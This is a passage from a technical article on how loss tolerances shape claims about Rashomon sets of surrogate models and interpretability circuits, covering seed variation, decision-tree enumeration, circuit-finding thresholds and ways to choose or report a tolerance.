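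A claim about a group of features can hold in every training run even when no claim about a single feature in the group does. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in different runs don't match individually but cover much the same set of directions. Similarly, in the credit-limit example, the surrogates divided the weight between income and spending differently but gave the same combined effect.

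*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applies a stricter standard, counting only features that pass into all four other seeds. Of 640 sampled features, 50 (8%) passed in one setting, 211 (33%) in another and 368 (58%) in a third. The features that passed usually accounted for more of the layer's variance than random sets of the same size, but in two autoencoders, most of the 200 random sets accounted for at least as much.

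### What a handful of seeds misses

Adding a fifth other seed could only lower those counts or leave them unchanged. A small number of runs tends to overstate agreement. If 5% of training runs produce a surrogate that contradicts a claim, there is a 77% chance that five runs will produce no such surrogate. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 59 runs.

The table shows how common contrary runs could still be after an analyst has found none.

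| Runs with no contrary surrogate | Highest share of contrary runs still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |

These limits apply only to surrogates that training can produce. Gradient descent tends to find some kinds of solution and not others, so a surrogate may lie within the tolerance and contradict the claim even though training never produces it, however many seeds are used.

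*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) measures how much retraining can miss. Using networks with one hidden layer on six tabular datasets, it compares three ways of finding models within the same tolerance on label loss. The first retrains with new seeds. The second randomly removes or rescales some of a trained network's weights and keeps the result if its loss stays within the tolerance. The third adjusts a trained network's weights to push its output for a chosen case towards a different label, stopping when the loss reaches the tolerance.

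Retrained networks usually disagreed the least. On a bank marketing dataset and a mammography dataset, they gave conflicting labels in almost no cases, while networks produced by random changes to the weights did so in many more cases at the same loss. Deliberate adjustment produced the most disagreement, but it took more than 1,000 times as long per model as random changes. An analyst with only the retrained networks would have wrongly reported almost complete agreement on those two datasets.

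Random changes are also limited, because they stay close to the network they start from. In very large model classes, retraining can reveal more disagreement, since each run may produce a quite different network. The paper therefore suggests retraining a few times and then making random changes to each resulting network.

### Searching for a contrary surrogate

These methods look for models with different predictions, which is the wrong target when surrogates are very faithful. Singh and Castillo (2026) prove in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that, in a large group of two-label classifiers with an average error rate of ℓ, two members drawn at random agree on at least about 1 − 2ℓ(1 − ℓ) of cases. With an average error rate of 35%, this minimum is about 54%.

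The same formula works for surrogates if ℓ is the rate at which a surrogate disagrees with the target network. If each surrogate disagrees with the target on 1% of inputs, any two surrogates must agree with each other on at least 98%. They can still use different features of an input to reach the same label.

In that study, Singh and Castillo built 78 scoring systems to predict whether people released from prison in Catalonia would return. All were within 0.01 of the best score on the training data. The weights they gave to individual factors varied widely, but two systems drawn at random still agreed on 91% of test cases. The researchers had searched for systems with similar error rates across demographic groups, so a search aimed at disagreement might have found more of it.

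To test a claim about a surrogate, we should therefore search for a surrogate that contradicts it. For "the model uses debt", we can remove debt from the inputs and train again. If the property doesn't depend on a single input, we can add a penalty for it to the faithfulness loss and increase the penalty until the property disappears. The excess loss of the resulting surrogate is an upper bound on the claim's breaking tolerance. We then need repeated training only to set the tolerance.

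### Listing every decision tree

For small decision trees, the analyst can list the whole set instead of only searching it. The listing programs take labels as input, so they can list surrogates if the analyst gives them the network's labels rather than the recorded ones.

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents a method that is guaranteed to find every tree within the tolerance. The paper compares it with several ordinary tree-fitting methods, which ran for a similar amount of time and used resampled data or random variation to produce trees. These methods produced many duplicates, and most of their trees fell outside the tolerance.

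Exact listing is slow when there are many features. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, speed it up by estimating early which branches are worth exploring. For each possible split, their program uses a quick method to complete the tree on both sides. If the completed tree's loss exceeds the tolerance, it abandons the split. Otherwise it explores each side in turn, allowing that side whatever loss the other leaves unused. On a customer dataset with 472 yes-or-no features, this took 35 seconds, compared with more than 34 hours for an exact method.

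The program can miss a tree when the quick method does badly on a split that has a good completion. With a tolerance of 3% of the best score, the program found more than 98% of the trees on average on the 22 datasets where Heile and colleagues could check against the exact list. On four datasets too large for exact listing, repeatedly fitting trees to resampled data for as long as the program ran found little or none of the set.

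Finding 98% of the trees is enough for most averages, but not for a claim about every tree, because a missing tree could contradict it. Heile and colleagues prove that the program will find every tree in the set if it searches with a sufficiently larger tolerance. The analyst can then discard the trees outside the original tolerance. How much larger the search tolerance must be depends on how far the quick method falls short of the best completion, and that shortfall is usually unknown without an exact search.

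A complete list also isn't always necessary. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng choose a small number of models whose explanations differ as much as possible. They report a range of explanations at least as wide as exhaustive listing gives, with up to about 100 times fewer models. A sample can't have a wider range than a complete list of the same set, so where theirs was wider, it must have included models that the list did not cover. A list of every decision tree leaves out any linear formula or small network that imitates the target equally well, and a claim that holds for all the trees may be false for one of those.

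## How loss thresholds change claims about circuits

A surrogate can be a separate model, such as a tree or a formula, or it can be made from the target network itself. Researchers do the latter by keeping some of the network's parts and replacing the signals that the other parts send. The parts may be neurons, attention heads (units that pass information between words) or single connections. The kept parts form a circuit, which researchers often present as the mechanism behind one behaviour, such as completing "John gave the drink to" with "Mary" when the sentence has already mentioned both people.

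### A class that contains the target network

A circuit turns an input into an output, so an analyst can measure its faithfulness loss by comparing its outputs with the whole network's. The analyst first has to choose what replaces the signals from the removed parts. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compare three options: zeros, each part's average signal over many prompts, and its signal on some other prompt, which they call resampling. The same kept parts can have a different loss under each option, so each option in effect produces a different surrogate.

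Most classes of surrogate exclude the target network, but the class of circuits includes it, because a circuit may keep every part. The best loss is therefore zero. An absolute cut-off and an excess cut-off are then the same, and a percentage cut-off allows no extra loss, since 10% of zero is zero. The whole network is always in the Rashomon set, even at zero tolerance, but it explains nothing, so the analyst has to look for small circuits and accept some loss. If only circuits with at most 5% of the parts are allowed, the best loss will usually be above zero, and the analyst can measure the tolerance from there.

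At the other extreme, the trivial surrogate is a circuit that keeps no parts and replaces every signal with zeros or averages, so its output is the same for every input.

Because the whole network has zero loss, an analyst can find an upper bound on the breaking tolerance of a claim such as "every faithful circuit uses head 7" by replacing the signal from head 7 alone and measuring the loss. If the loss is 0.02, the network without that head is a circuit that contradicts the claim, so the claim's breaking tolerance is at most 0.02. The bound doesn't apply if circuit size is limited, because a small circuit may have no room for the other heads that would substitute for head 7.

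### Three ways of writing the cut-off

Some programs test one connection at a time and permanently remove it if doing so raises the loss by less than a threshold, such as 0.001. This threshold does not determine the loss of the final circuit, since 200 removals that each add 0.0009 add 0.18 in total. Other programs learn a score for each part and keep the parts that score above 0.5. Because this threshold applies to scores rather than loss, the analyst has to measure the finished circuit's loss to find the equivalent tolerance.

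A target loss is a simpler, absolute cut-off. The program searches for the smallest circuit whose loss is at most a stated number.

The third way is to require a share of recovered performance, such as 90%. One version of this share is

recovered share = 1 − (circuit's loss) / (empty circuit's loss)

This has the same form as R², with the empty circuit as the baseline. If the empty circuit has a loss of 2.0, recovering 90% means a loss of at most 0.2. On a task where the empty circuit has a loss of 0.5, it means a loss of at most 0.05. The replacement signals matter too. If zeros disrupt the network so badly that the empty circuit's loss is 5.0, a circuit with a loss of 0.5 counts as recovering 90%.

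Whichever cut-off they use, these programs normally return one circuit, which cannot show that other circuits with the same loss need the same parts.

### One set of networks at five loss budgets

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, varied a target loss directly. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to write the next step of short logic proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Four of the nine tasks needed one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. The other five combined rules, as in proving "(p and q) or r". Sheng and Fu generated the proofs themselves, so they knew which rules each one required.

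The sweep covered 90 networks across two training distributions, three starting points, five levels of weight sparsity and three seeds. All the networks finished with the same round of reinforcement learning on multi-rule proofs. Before that, they had learned single-rule proofs only, multi-rule proofs only, or a curriculum that began with single-rule proofs and gradually added multi-rule proofs.

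For each network and task, a program ranked the parts by a learned score. It then looked for the smallest circuit of top-ranked parts whose loss was within the budget. Sheng and Fu used a budget of 0.12 for their main comparison, then tried four other budgets with the same ranking. The last column of the table orders the starting points by the average share of parts in their circuits on multi-rule proofs.

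| Loss budget | Searches that met it | Average share of parts kept | Starting points, largest circuits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 30% | 36% | curriculum, single-rule, multi-rule |
| 0.08 | 63% | 28% | single-rule, curriculum, multi-rule |
| 0.12 | 71% | 25% | single-rule, curriculum, multi-rule |
| 0.16 | 74% | 24% | single-rule, curriculum, multi-rule |
| 0.20 | 76% | 24% | single-rule, curriculum, multi-rule |

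An analyst using a budget of 0.04 would report that networks trained on the curriculum have the largest circuits, but at 0.08 or more would report that networks trained first on single-rule proofs do. Sheng and Fu instead emphasise that the order of circuit sizes is the same whether the program treats a head's query and key (which together determine what the head attends to) as one part or two. This is true at every budget, but the order reverses between 0.04 and 0.08 under both treatments, so the claim about which networks have the largest circuits still depends on the budget.

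The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because 70% of the searches at a tolerance of 0.04 failed to meet it. When a search failed, the program kept the lowest-loss candidate it had found. The comparison at 0.04 is therefore mostly between circuits outside the tolerance, and the order may depend as much on this fallback rule as on the networks. At 0.08 and above, where most searches succeeded, the order never changed.

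Some of the failures may come from the choice of loss. Sheng and Fu measured loss against the correct proof step, so it reflects accuracy rather than faithfulness to the network. After reinforcement learning, the networks that began with single-rule proofs solved only about 4% to 6% of the multi-rule proofs. In such a network, perhaps no circuit, not even the whole network, could meet the budget. If the loss measured departure from the network's own output, the whole network would have zero loss and could meet any budget.

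The sweep also explored very little of the Rashomon set. All the circuits for one network and task come from the top of the same ranking, so the smaller circuits are always contained in the larger ones. If a part drops out of the selected circuit at 0.08, the claim "every circuit within the budget uses this part" is false at that budget. If the part stays in the selected circuit up to 0.20, the claim may still be false, because a circuit built from a different ranking might not need it.

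### Choices that mattered more than the budget

Sheng and Fu also extracted what they call a core circuit, which includes only neurons and the outputs of attention heads. They selected it by how often it gave the correct proof step, without a loss budget. The curriculum networks had the smallest core circuits, with 51% of the parts in one training distribution and 67% in the other. In the sweep, however, the networks trained first on multi-rule proofs had the smallest circuits at every budget from 0.04 to 0.20. Which networks have the smallest circuits therefore depends on the kind of circuit extracted.

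The claim that two networks share a circuit depended heavily on a detail unrelated to loss. Sheng and Fu compared a dense network with one that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. For each, they listed the ten heads with the most connections in the circuit. On proofs that both networks solved, the lists had a Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members) of 0.666, which means they shared about eight of their ten heads.

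Many heads were tied, however, and the program had broken ties in numerical order. If the tenth place falls within a large group of ties, this rule tends to pick the same low-numbered heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head in ten, even though the circuits and their losses had not changed.

The unit of comparison also mattered. When Sheng and Fu grouped connections by layer and type and compared the top ten groups, the overlap was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance. All the loss-budgeted circuits in these comparisons used a budget of 0.15, so the effect of the budget on overlap remains an open question, and the fall from 0.666 to 0.028 is not an effect of tolerance.

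### Many circuits with zero error

If several circuits have zero error, a stricter tolerance cannot help identify the right one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such circuits in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own, counted how often its answer differed from the full network's, and found 85 circuits with zero error.

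They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates, by assigning every neuron a gate that matched its activity. The 85 circuits had 45,543 such readings, an average of about 536 each. Another network of the same shape had 59 zero-error circuits and 114,230 readings. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000.

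Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched its last few layers, which had three neurons each before the output. They found 3,209 zero-error circuits there. The earlier layers were too large to search, but if they contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

Lowering the tolerance cannot reduce these numbers, because every circuit counted is already in the set at zero tolerance. Raising it slightly may not change them. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the error rate on them, ignoring any added noise, must be a multiple of 25%, and every tolerance below 25 percentage points admits the same circuits.

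Comparing numerical outputs instead of answers would probably break most of the ties among the 85 circuits by giving them slightly different losses. But the whole network would then be the best circuit, and the order of the rest would depend on differences too small to change any answer. Preferring the circuit with the fewest parts would also shorten the list, though Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation. They question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account.

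The experiments varied the training loss at which training stopped, from 0.1 down to 0.000001. Networks stopped at 0.1 had fewer circuits, but the number did not change significantly across the lower cut-offs. This suggests that the many circuits are not simply a result of incomplete training. The faithfulness tolerance stayed at zero throughout, so these experiments did not test its effect.

Méloux and colleagues counted the 85 zero-error circuits but did not list their common features, some of which follow from the task. Every circuit must use both inputs, because XOR depends on both. If the neurons' activation function never decreases, some hidden layer must also keep at least two neurons. With one neuron per layer, the output could only rise or only fall as the inputs' weighted sum increased, and no such function computes XOR.

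These shared properties hold for any network of this design that computes XOR, so they don't distinguish this network from the others. The claim "every zero-error circuit uses this particular neuron" would be more informative, because another XOR network might not satisfy it. This claim is easy to check against the complete list of 85 circuits. If any circuit omits the neuron, the claim's breaking tolerance is zero. If none does, the neuron is indispensable at zero tolerance, even though the circuits differ in other ways.

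### How much error an interpretation may have

The gate readings add a second approximation, since an algorithm may describe a circuit only roughly. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) formally define an interpretation as a simpler causal model whose variables correspond to groups of the circuit's variables, with the same causal relations. An interpretation is η-faithful if its output differs from the circuit's by at most η across the task's inputs.

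η is an absolute limit on the distance between the algorithm and the circuit. Sun and Toneva require the circuit to match the network exactly. If an analyst instead lets the circuit differ from the network by up to τ, measured with the same distance, the algorithm may differ from the network by up to η + τ. Reporting only η or only τ therefore understates how far the algorithm may be from the network.

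Sun and Toneva call a circuit an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation describes it to within η. Raising η can add implementations but never remove any, just as raising ε can only add surrogates.

Sun and Toneva count two interpretations as equivalent if their sets of implementations are close together, which avoids having to choose one circuit out of many. But whether two interpretations count as equivalent depends on the tolerance, η. Suppose one algorithm adds two numbers, and another adds them and rounds the sum to the nearest whole number. A circuit that adds exactly can differ from the rounding algorithm by as much as 0.5. If η is 0.1, the circuit implements only the algorithm that doesn't round. If η is 0.5, it implements both, provided its internal steps can also be matched to both. Sun and Toneva note that if η is large enough, every interpretation fits every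 circuit, so all interpretations become equivalent.

One of their theorems puts an upper limit on the distance between two interpretations, based on how similar the networks' internal activity is. The limit depends indirectly on η because it includes the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, which can't shrink as η rises. When η is loose, the theorem can't rule out that networks with identical activity implement quite different algorithms.

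Their experiments suggest that internal activity can distinguish algorithms when no tolerance on outputs would. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so an accuracy cut-off of 96% would have admitted them all. When scored from 0 to 1 on the similarity of their internal activity, pairs of networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

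### A score that prefers the worse circuit

Using a tolerance also assumes that the loss ranks circuits in roughly the right order. Geng and colleagues tested this with four tasks in small pretrained language models, including the one about John and Mary. For each task, they ran four circuit-finding programs 30 times each, keeping circuits the same size. Each circuit's faithfulness score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the network's output probabilities on 100 prompts (lower is better). Its behavioural score was how often it gave the network's answer on 100 other prompts, except in one task that asked for a later year, where any valid year counted.

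With resampled signals, the circuit with worse behaviour had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. A score unrelated to behaviour would misrank about half of the untied pairs. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and ACDC prunes connections by testing replacements.

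Many of these pairs were probably close to ties. The average behavioural gap in the misranked pairs was between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points, depending on the program. With 100 prompts, the gap between two circuits has a standard error of up to 1.7 points if only one of them matches the network on 3% of the prompts and they agree on the rest. Some of the misranking may therefore come from sampling noise in the behavioural score, and the range of 13.2% to 24.4% probably overstates how often the faithfulness score leads to ranking errors that matter.

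To measure how often the mistakes are large, Geng and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they replaced some parts of published circuits for the same four tasks. This gave 630 circuits without using a search program. The table shows how often the divergence misranked pairs of circuits of the same size.

| Signals from removed parts | Pairs misranked | Pairs misranked with a gap of at least 5 points |
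|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| Average | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% |

Large mistakes are rare with resampling and common with zeros. But Geng and colleagues always measured behaviour with resampled signals, which may favour resampling in this comparison. The last row shows that two replacement rules often disagree by a wide margin, so calling one of them right needs a further argument. Geng and colleagues argue from ten artificial networks with known mechanisms, where the true circuits matched the network on 97% to 100% of answers under the behavioural score.

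Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion, in which a kept head still reads signals from removed parts that are now foreign to the prompt. A circuit can score well because it works despite these signals, even if it reproduces the network's behaviour less well. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the divergence misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the network's original signals. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair and, for 96 pairs, found one that corrected the order on both sets. For 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. They caution that restored signals may give a circuit information it could not compute itself, so the test can diagnose the misranking but should not replace the score.

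When divergence misranks circuits, a tolerance on it can admit a worse circuit and exclude a better one. Suppose circuit M has a divergence of 0.10 and gives the network's answer on 90% of prompts, while circuit N has a divergence of 0.13 and gives it on 97%. M uses a certain head and N does not. If M has the lowest divergence of any circuit of that size, a tolerance of 0.02 above that minimum admits M and excludes N. "The circuit uses this head" may then count as a shared property, even though N matches the network more often without using the head. Raising the tolerance to 0.03 admits N but also keeps M, so no tolerance on this score can admit N without M.

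For someone who believes only what all the circuits share, leaving N out is a more serious error than keeping M, because leaving N out allows a false claim to remain, while keeping M can only remove claims. This is a reason to loosen the tolerance when the score is unreliable. If a worse circuit never outscores a better one by more than 0.03, a tolerance of 0.03 admits every circuit that behaves better than the top-scoring one. The analyst can also build a separate set for each replacement rule and keep only the claims that hold in all of them.

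Switching to another faithfulness score helps less. Geng and colleagues tried two others, both based on the gap between right and wrong answers. Under resampling, these misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs on the four tasks, compared with 18.0% for the divergence. Sometimes all three scores ranked the same worse circuit above the better one.

### Scoring circuits at many sizes

Benchmarks can avoid a single cut-off by scoring a program's circuits at a range of sizes and combining the results, for instance by measuring the area under a curve of recovered performance against size. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a 2025 project to standardise tests of methods for locating circuits, does this. A program then can't get a high score by doing well only at a size or loss that the benchmark's designers chose.

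The range of sizes is still a choice, though. The table gives invented figures for two programs.

| Share of parts kept | Program 1 recovers | Program 2 recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 40% |
| 5% | 80% | 85% |
| 20% | 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 97% | 97% |

Program 1 is ahead by 77% to 73% when averaged over the first three sizes, but Program 2 is ahead by 92% to 89% over the last three. The top row matters most to someone who needs a circuit small enough to read, and an average gives that row no special weight. An average would also have hidden the reversal between budgets of 0.04 and 0.08 in the Lean networks.

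Averaging over sizes also doesn't correct a score that misranks circuits of the same size. It ranks programs, but claims about a network concern its parts. To find out whether a head is indispensable, the analyst still has to find the breaking tolerance of "the circuit uses this head" at each size. If it is 0.3 among circuits with 1% of the parts and 0.01 among those with 20%, the head matters in very small circuits, but larger ones can replace it with little extra loss. Whether an extra loss of 0.01 is small enough to ignore depends on what the circuit is for.

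## Choosing a tolerance when noise does not settle it

Sampling error and variation between training runs set a lower limit for the tolerance. With plenty of inputs and a stable training procedure, that limit can be close to zero, and the analyst still has to decide how far above it to set the tolerance. Some analysts read the tolerance off a curve. Others base it on the surrogate's intended use or on the loss of the trivial surrogate. An analyst can also report the tolerance at which each claim fails instead of choosing one.

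### Elbows and plateaus

Laberge and colleagues plot utility against the tolerance and look for an elbow, where a steep fall turns into a gentle one. They do this because they don't want their statements to fail if somebody accepts slightly more error. A small increase in the tolerance removes many statements just to the left of the elbow but few just to the right.

Stability alone can't justify choosing the elbow, though. The curve is flattest where utility is zero, because no statements are left to lose. An analyst who stops at the elbow does so partly because some statements remain there.

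The elbow also moves with the range of the plot. One way to find it is to join the two ends of the curve with a straight line and take the point furthest below that line. Suppose utility declines as e^(−ε/0.01). If the plot ends at a tolerance of 0.1, the elbow is at 0.023, where 10% of the statements remain. Extending the plot to 1 moves the elbow to 0.046, where 1% remain.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* bases its tolerance on a plateau in the number of admitted models. It trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets and admitted those with a squared error at most 15% above the best, which gave 16 models for Californian house prices and 27 for wine quality. On the housing data, the number stayed at 16 from a tolerance of about 10% upwards, and the paper chose 15% as a midpoint of this stable range. Every tolerance on such a plateau admits the same models, so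 the choice between them can't affect any claim.

But the plateau may come from the choice of candidates. All 16 housing models use boosting, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The pool had four boosting designs, apparently with four random seeds each, so the 16 are probably all of its boosting models. The plateau would then be the gap between boosting and the next-best family, and a few models of intermediate quality could fill it.

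The paper shows no curve for the wine data, where 11 of the 27 models use boosting. If each design had four seeds, the 15% cut-off must separate some models that differ only in their seed, because 11 is not a multiple of four. The researchers call the threshold an empirical selection.

A curve may also measure something other than agreement. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (Kale, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2026) predicts systems such as wind power and road traffic. From the admitted models, it picks the one whose forecasts lead to the best decisions, such as how much power to dispatch. Decision quality stayed within 5% of its peak for tolerances from 0.02 to 0.15, and the paper uses 0.05 by default. A tighter tolerance excludes models that would have led to better decisions, and a looser one admits poor forecasters.

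This range shows that the tolerance hardly matters for picking one useful model, but not that the admitted models have the same properties in common at 0.15 as at 0.02. In the same experiments, the number of admitted models grew roughly exponentially with the tolerance, and a property is no longer shared if even one new model lacks it.

*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) has the same limitation for this purpose. In one example, it recommends a tolerance of 0.016 because the average test accuracy of the admitted models peaks there. That peak is a reason to use those models for prediction, but they could still agree on very little at that tolerance.

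### What the surrogate is for

Laberge and colleagues' second reason for their house-price tolerance is that 200 dollars is negligible for houses costing 50,000 to 500,000 dollars. On this reasoning, the analyst sets the tolerance at the point where a surrogate's unfaithfulness would start to matter for its intended use. Choosing the margin for an equivalence test requires the same judgement.

The loss has to be in units that somebody can judge. The regularised loss for Laberge and colleagues' COMPAS models had no interpretable units, so they used a percentage instead.

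Suppose that one unit of output in the credit-limit example is 1,000 dollars and that the best surrogate's loss is 0.05. The best surrogate's typical (root-mean-square) difference from the network is √0.05 units, or about 224 dollars. A surrogate at tolerance ε differs by √(0.05 + ε) units. If the lender would accept a typical difference of 250 dollars, the tolerance is 0.0125. At that tolerance, the claim "w₃ is positive" fails and the other four claims hold.

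The three most fragile claims fail at typical differences of 245, 254 and 257 dollars. Few lenders could explain why 250 dollars is acceptable but 260 is not, so they can't use practical stakes to settle these claims. The remaining two claims fail at 424 and 791 dollars. A lender who would accept 300 dollars but not 400 can rely on both without choosing an exact tolerance.

A small average loss can also come with large changes for individuals. Dai and colleagues compared randomly drawn models with the most accurate one on the German credit data. At a tolerance of two percentage points of accuracy, the random models gave a different answer for 12% of people on average. This can happen because changing the answer for someone whose outcome is about equally likely to go either way barely lowers accuracy.

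The prediction changes that a tolerance allows may affect some groups more than others. At a tolerance of 0.004, Dai and colleagues found a model that gave men and women positive predictions at the same rate. Its predictions differed from the most accurate model's for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Anyone who sets a tolerance based on average loss should check how much it lets predictions change for particular people and groups.

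Dai and colleagues advise companies to use the largest tolerance their business can accept. Under American discrimination law, a company can be liable if a less discriminatory model would have met its needs, and a larger tolerance gives the company more models in which to look for one. A larger tolerance also leaves fewer properties that all the models share. The advice still makes sense for someone looking for shared properties, because any property shared at the largest acceptable tolerance is also shared at every smaller one.

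The largest acceptable tolerance may differ from claim to claim. A regulator who uses a surrogate to check whether a network penalises older applicants will not set anyone's credit limit with it, so an error of 300 dollars in its outputs may do no harm. A wrong answer about age could do a lot of harm. The regulator therefore has reason to test the claim about age at a looser tolerance than a less important claim.

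### A share of the gap to the trivial surrogate

When nobody can quantify the harm of unfaithfulness, the analyst can set the tolerance as a fraction of the gap between the best surrogate's loss and the trivial surrogate's. The tolerance should be smaller than the whole gap, because otherwise it admits the trivial surrogate, which responds to no input, and then there is no input that every admitted surrogate responds to.

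In the credit-limit example, that gap is 0.602, so a 5% share gives a tolerance of about 0.030. Only "w₁ is positive" and "w₁ + w₂ is positive" hold at that tolerance.

When the loss is a mean squared difference, a 5% share admits every surrogate that keeps at least 95% of the best surrogate's R². Unlike a percentage of the best loss, the share doesn't shrink toward zero when the best surrogate is almost perfect. It also stays the same if the units of the network's output change.

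Kale and colleagues multiply a related scale, the gap between their best and worst candidates, by a factor that grows with the length of the forecast. One failed candidate can greatly widen that gap. The trivial surrogate is a steadier reference point because its loss depends only on the network's outputs and the inputs.

A small share can still be a loose tolerance. With a 5% share, a linear surrogate's outputs can differ from the best surrogate's by up to √0.05, or about 22%, of the standard deviation of the best surrogate's outputs. In the loan example, 5% of the gap is 6.05, which is more than the best surrogate's loss of 4.0. This tolerance admits surrogates A, B and C, and no input is common to all three.

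The rule also depends on which inputs the analyst uses. Suppose the analyst adds applicants to the credit-limit data until incomes vary twice as widely, while the best weights and correlations stay the same. The gap grows from 0.602 to 1.87, but the breaking tolerance of "w₃ is positive" stays at 0.010. A 1% share, which was tight enough to keep that claim, is now too loose.

For a classifier that gives almost every input the same label, the gap between the trivial surrogate and the best one may be tiny. If the trivial surrogate disagrees with the network on 1% of inputs and the best surrogate on 0.4%, 5% of the gap is 0.03 percentage points, or three inputs in 10,000. Sampling error could easily exceed that, in which case the analyst would need to raise the tolerance to the noise floor.

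The trivial surrogate fixes the top of the scale but gives no reason to choose 5%. All five claims in the original example hold at 1%, but only two hold at 3%. A standard share would make studies easier to compare, but it would still be a convention.

### Reporting each claim's breaking tolerance

An analyst who doesn't want to defend one tolerance can report the breaking tolerance of each claim beside the noise floors. The table does this for the credit-limit example, with 30 observations and the same dollar units as before. Sampling error gives a joint noise floor of 0.013 for all claims of this form. Least squares always returns the same surrogate, so the floor from training variation is zero.

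| Claim | Breaking tolerance | Typical difference from the network at that point | Share of the gap to the trivial surrogate | Multiple of the joint noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₃ is positive | 0.010 | $245 | 1.7% | 0.8 |
| w₂ is positive | 0.0144 | $254 | 2.4% | 1.1 |
| w₁ exceeds w₂ | 0.016 | $257 | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| w₁ is positive | 0.130 | $424 | 22% | 10 |
| w₁ + w₂ is positive | 0.576 | $791 | 96% | 44 |

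The claim about age fails at a tolerance below the noise floor, so 30 observations are too few to support it. The next two claims fail just above the floor, and a reader who would accept surrogates about 35 dollars further from the network than the best one should drop them. The last two hold at tolerances well above the floor. Readers who choose tolerances of 0.02 and 0.12 will assert the same two claims, because no listed claim fails between 0.016 and 0.130.

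The analyst should also describe the most faithful model that contradicts each claim. In the row for w₂, that model ignores spending and puts more weight on income. A reader who knows that the network never receives income directly could reject that model as an explanation, which would raise the claim's breaking tolerance.

These numbers are exact only because the surrogates are linear. For small neural networks or circuits, the analyst would usually have only upper bounds. The analyst should label them as upper bounds, because they can show that a claim is fragile but not that it is robust.

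A full report can also be too long to read. For the house-price study, it would have 173,520 rows, so the analyst would have to choose which to show or combine them into a curve. A reader who has to approve or reject a network would still need a cut-off.

### When the wish for conclusions sets the tolerance

Laberge and colleagues describe tuning the tolerance as a trade-off in which it should be high enough to show how far good models differ, but low enough that the analyst can still make some statements. The second condition is open to objection because what the surrogates share depends on the network, the inputs, the loss and the model class, and the analyst's need for something to report is not evidence about any of them. If the surrogates share almost nothing at every tolerance that the noise and the intended use would justify, the lack of agreement is the finding. Tightening the tolerance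 until a ranking appears may only produce accidental agreement.

Honest analysts can do this without noticing. Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, write that researchers tend to favour their own hypotheses when they have a lot of discretion and many options, lack an objective way to rank the options, and can see the result each one gives. An analyst who picks a tolerance from a utility curve is in much the same position.

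The preference for more statements can also affect the choice of model class. In the house-price study, test error did not clearly separate the three classes of spline, so Laberge and colleagues chose the class whose utility fell most slowly. This choice preserved more statements but doesn't show that the class describes house prices better than the other two.

A company that wants to deny that its network relies on race could loosen the tolerance until some surrogate ignores race. To guard against bias in either direction, an analyst can choose a tolerance that makes the preferred conclusion harder to reach, which means a loose one to show agreement and a tight one to show disagreement. The 2% tolerance in the COMPAS study fits this rule, because Laberge and colleagues wanted to show that competing models disagreed, and a small tolerance made disagreeing models harder to find.

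An analyst left with few claims can also ask a coarser question instead of tightening the tolerance, such as whether the combined weight of income and spending is positive.

One reply to the objection is to fix the rule before seeing any results. This prevents the analyst from adjusting the tolerance to save a favourite claim, but only if the rule leaves nothing to judgement. A rule such as "use the elbow" isn't enough, because the analyst could still change the range of the plot. The analyst also has to fix in advance the loss, the inputs, the model class and how hard to search for contrary models, since each of these can change which claims hold.

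Even analysts who follow a complete plan may rely on an arbitrary tolerance. With a best loss of 0.05, one analyst might commit to a tolerance of 10% of that loss, or 0.005, and later assert all five claims about credit limits. Another might commit to 5% of the gap to the trivial surrogate and assert only two. Coker and colleagues similarly argue that reasonable, unbiased researchers could still reach different conclusions after registering their methods in advance.

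A second reply is to publish the results for every tolerance. Coker and colleagues come close to this with their "hacking interval", where "hacking" means an honest choice among reasonable methods. In one version, the analyst reports the lowest and highest values of a result over all models whose loss is within a set limit. If the interval is narrow, no other model within that limit could change the result much. If it is wide but published results all fall close together, Coker and colleagues suspect that the researchers share a bias.

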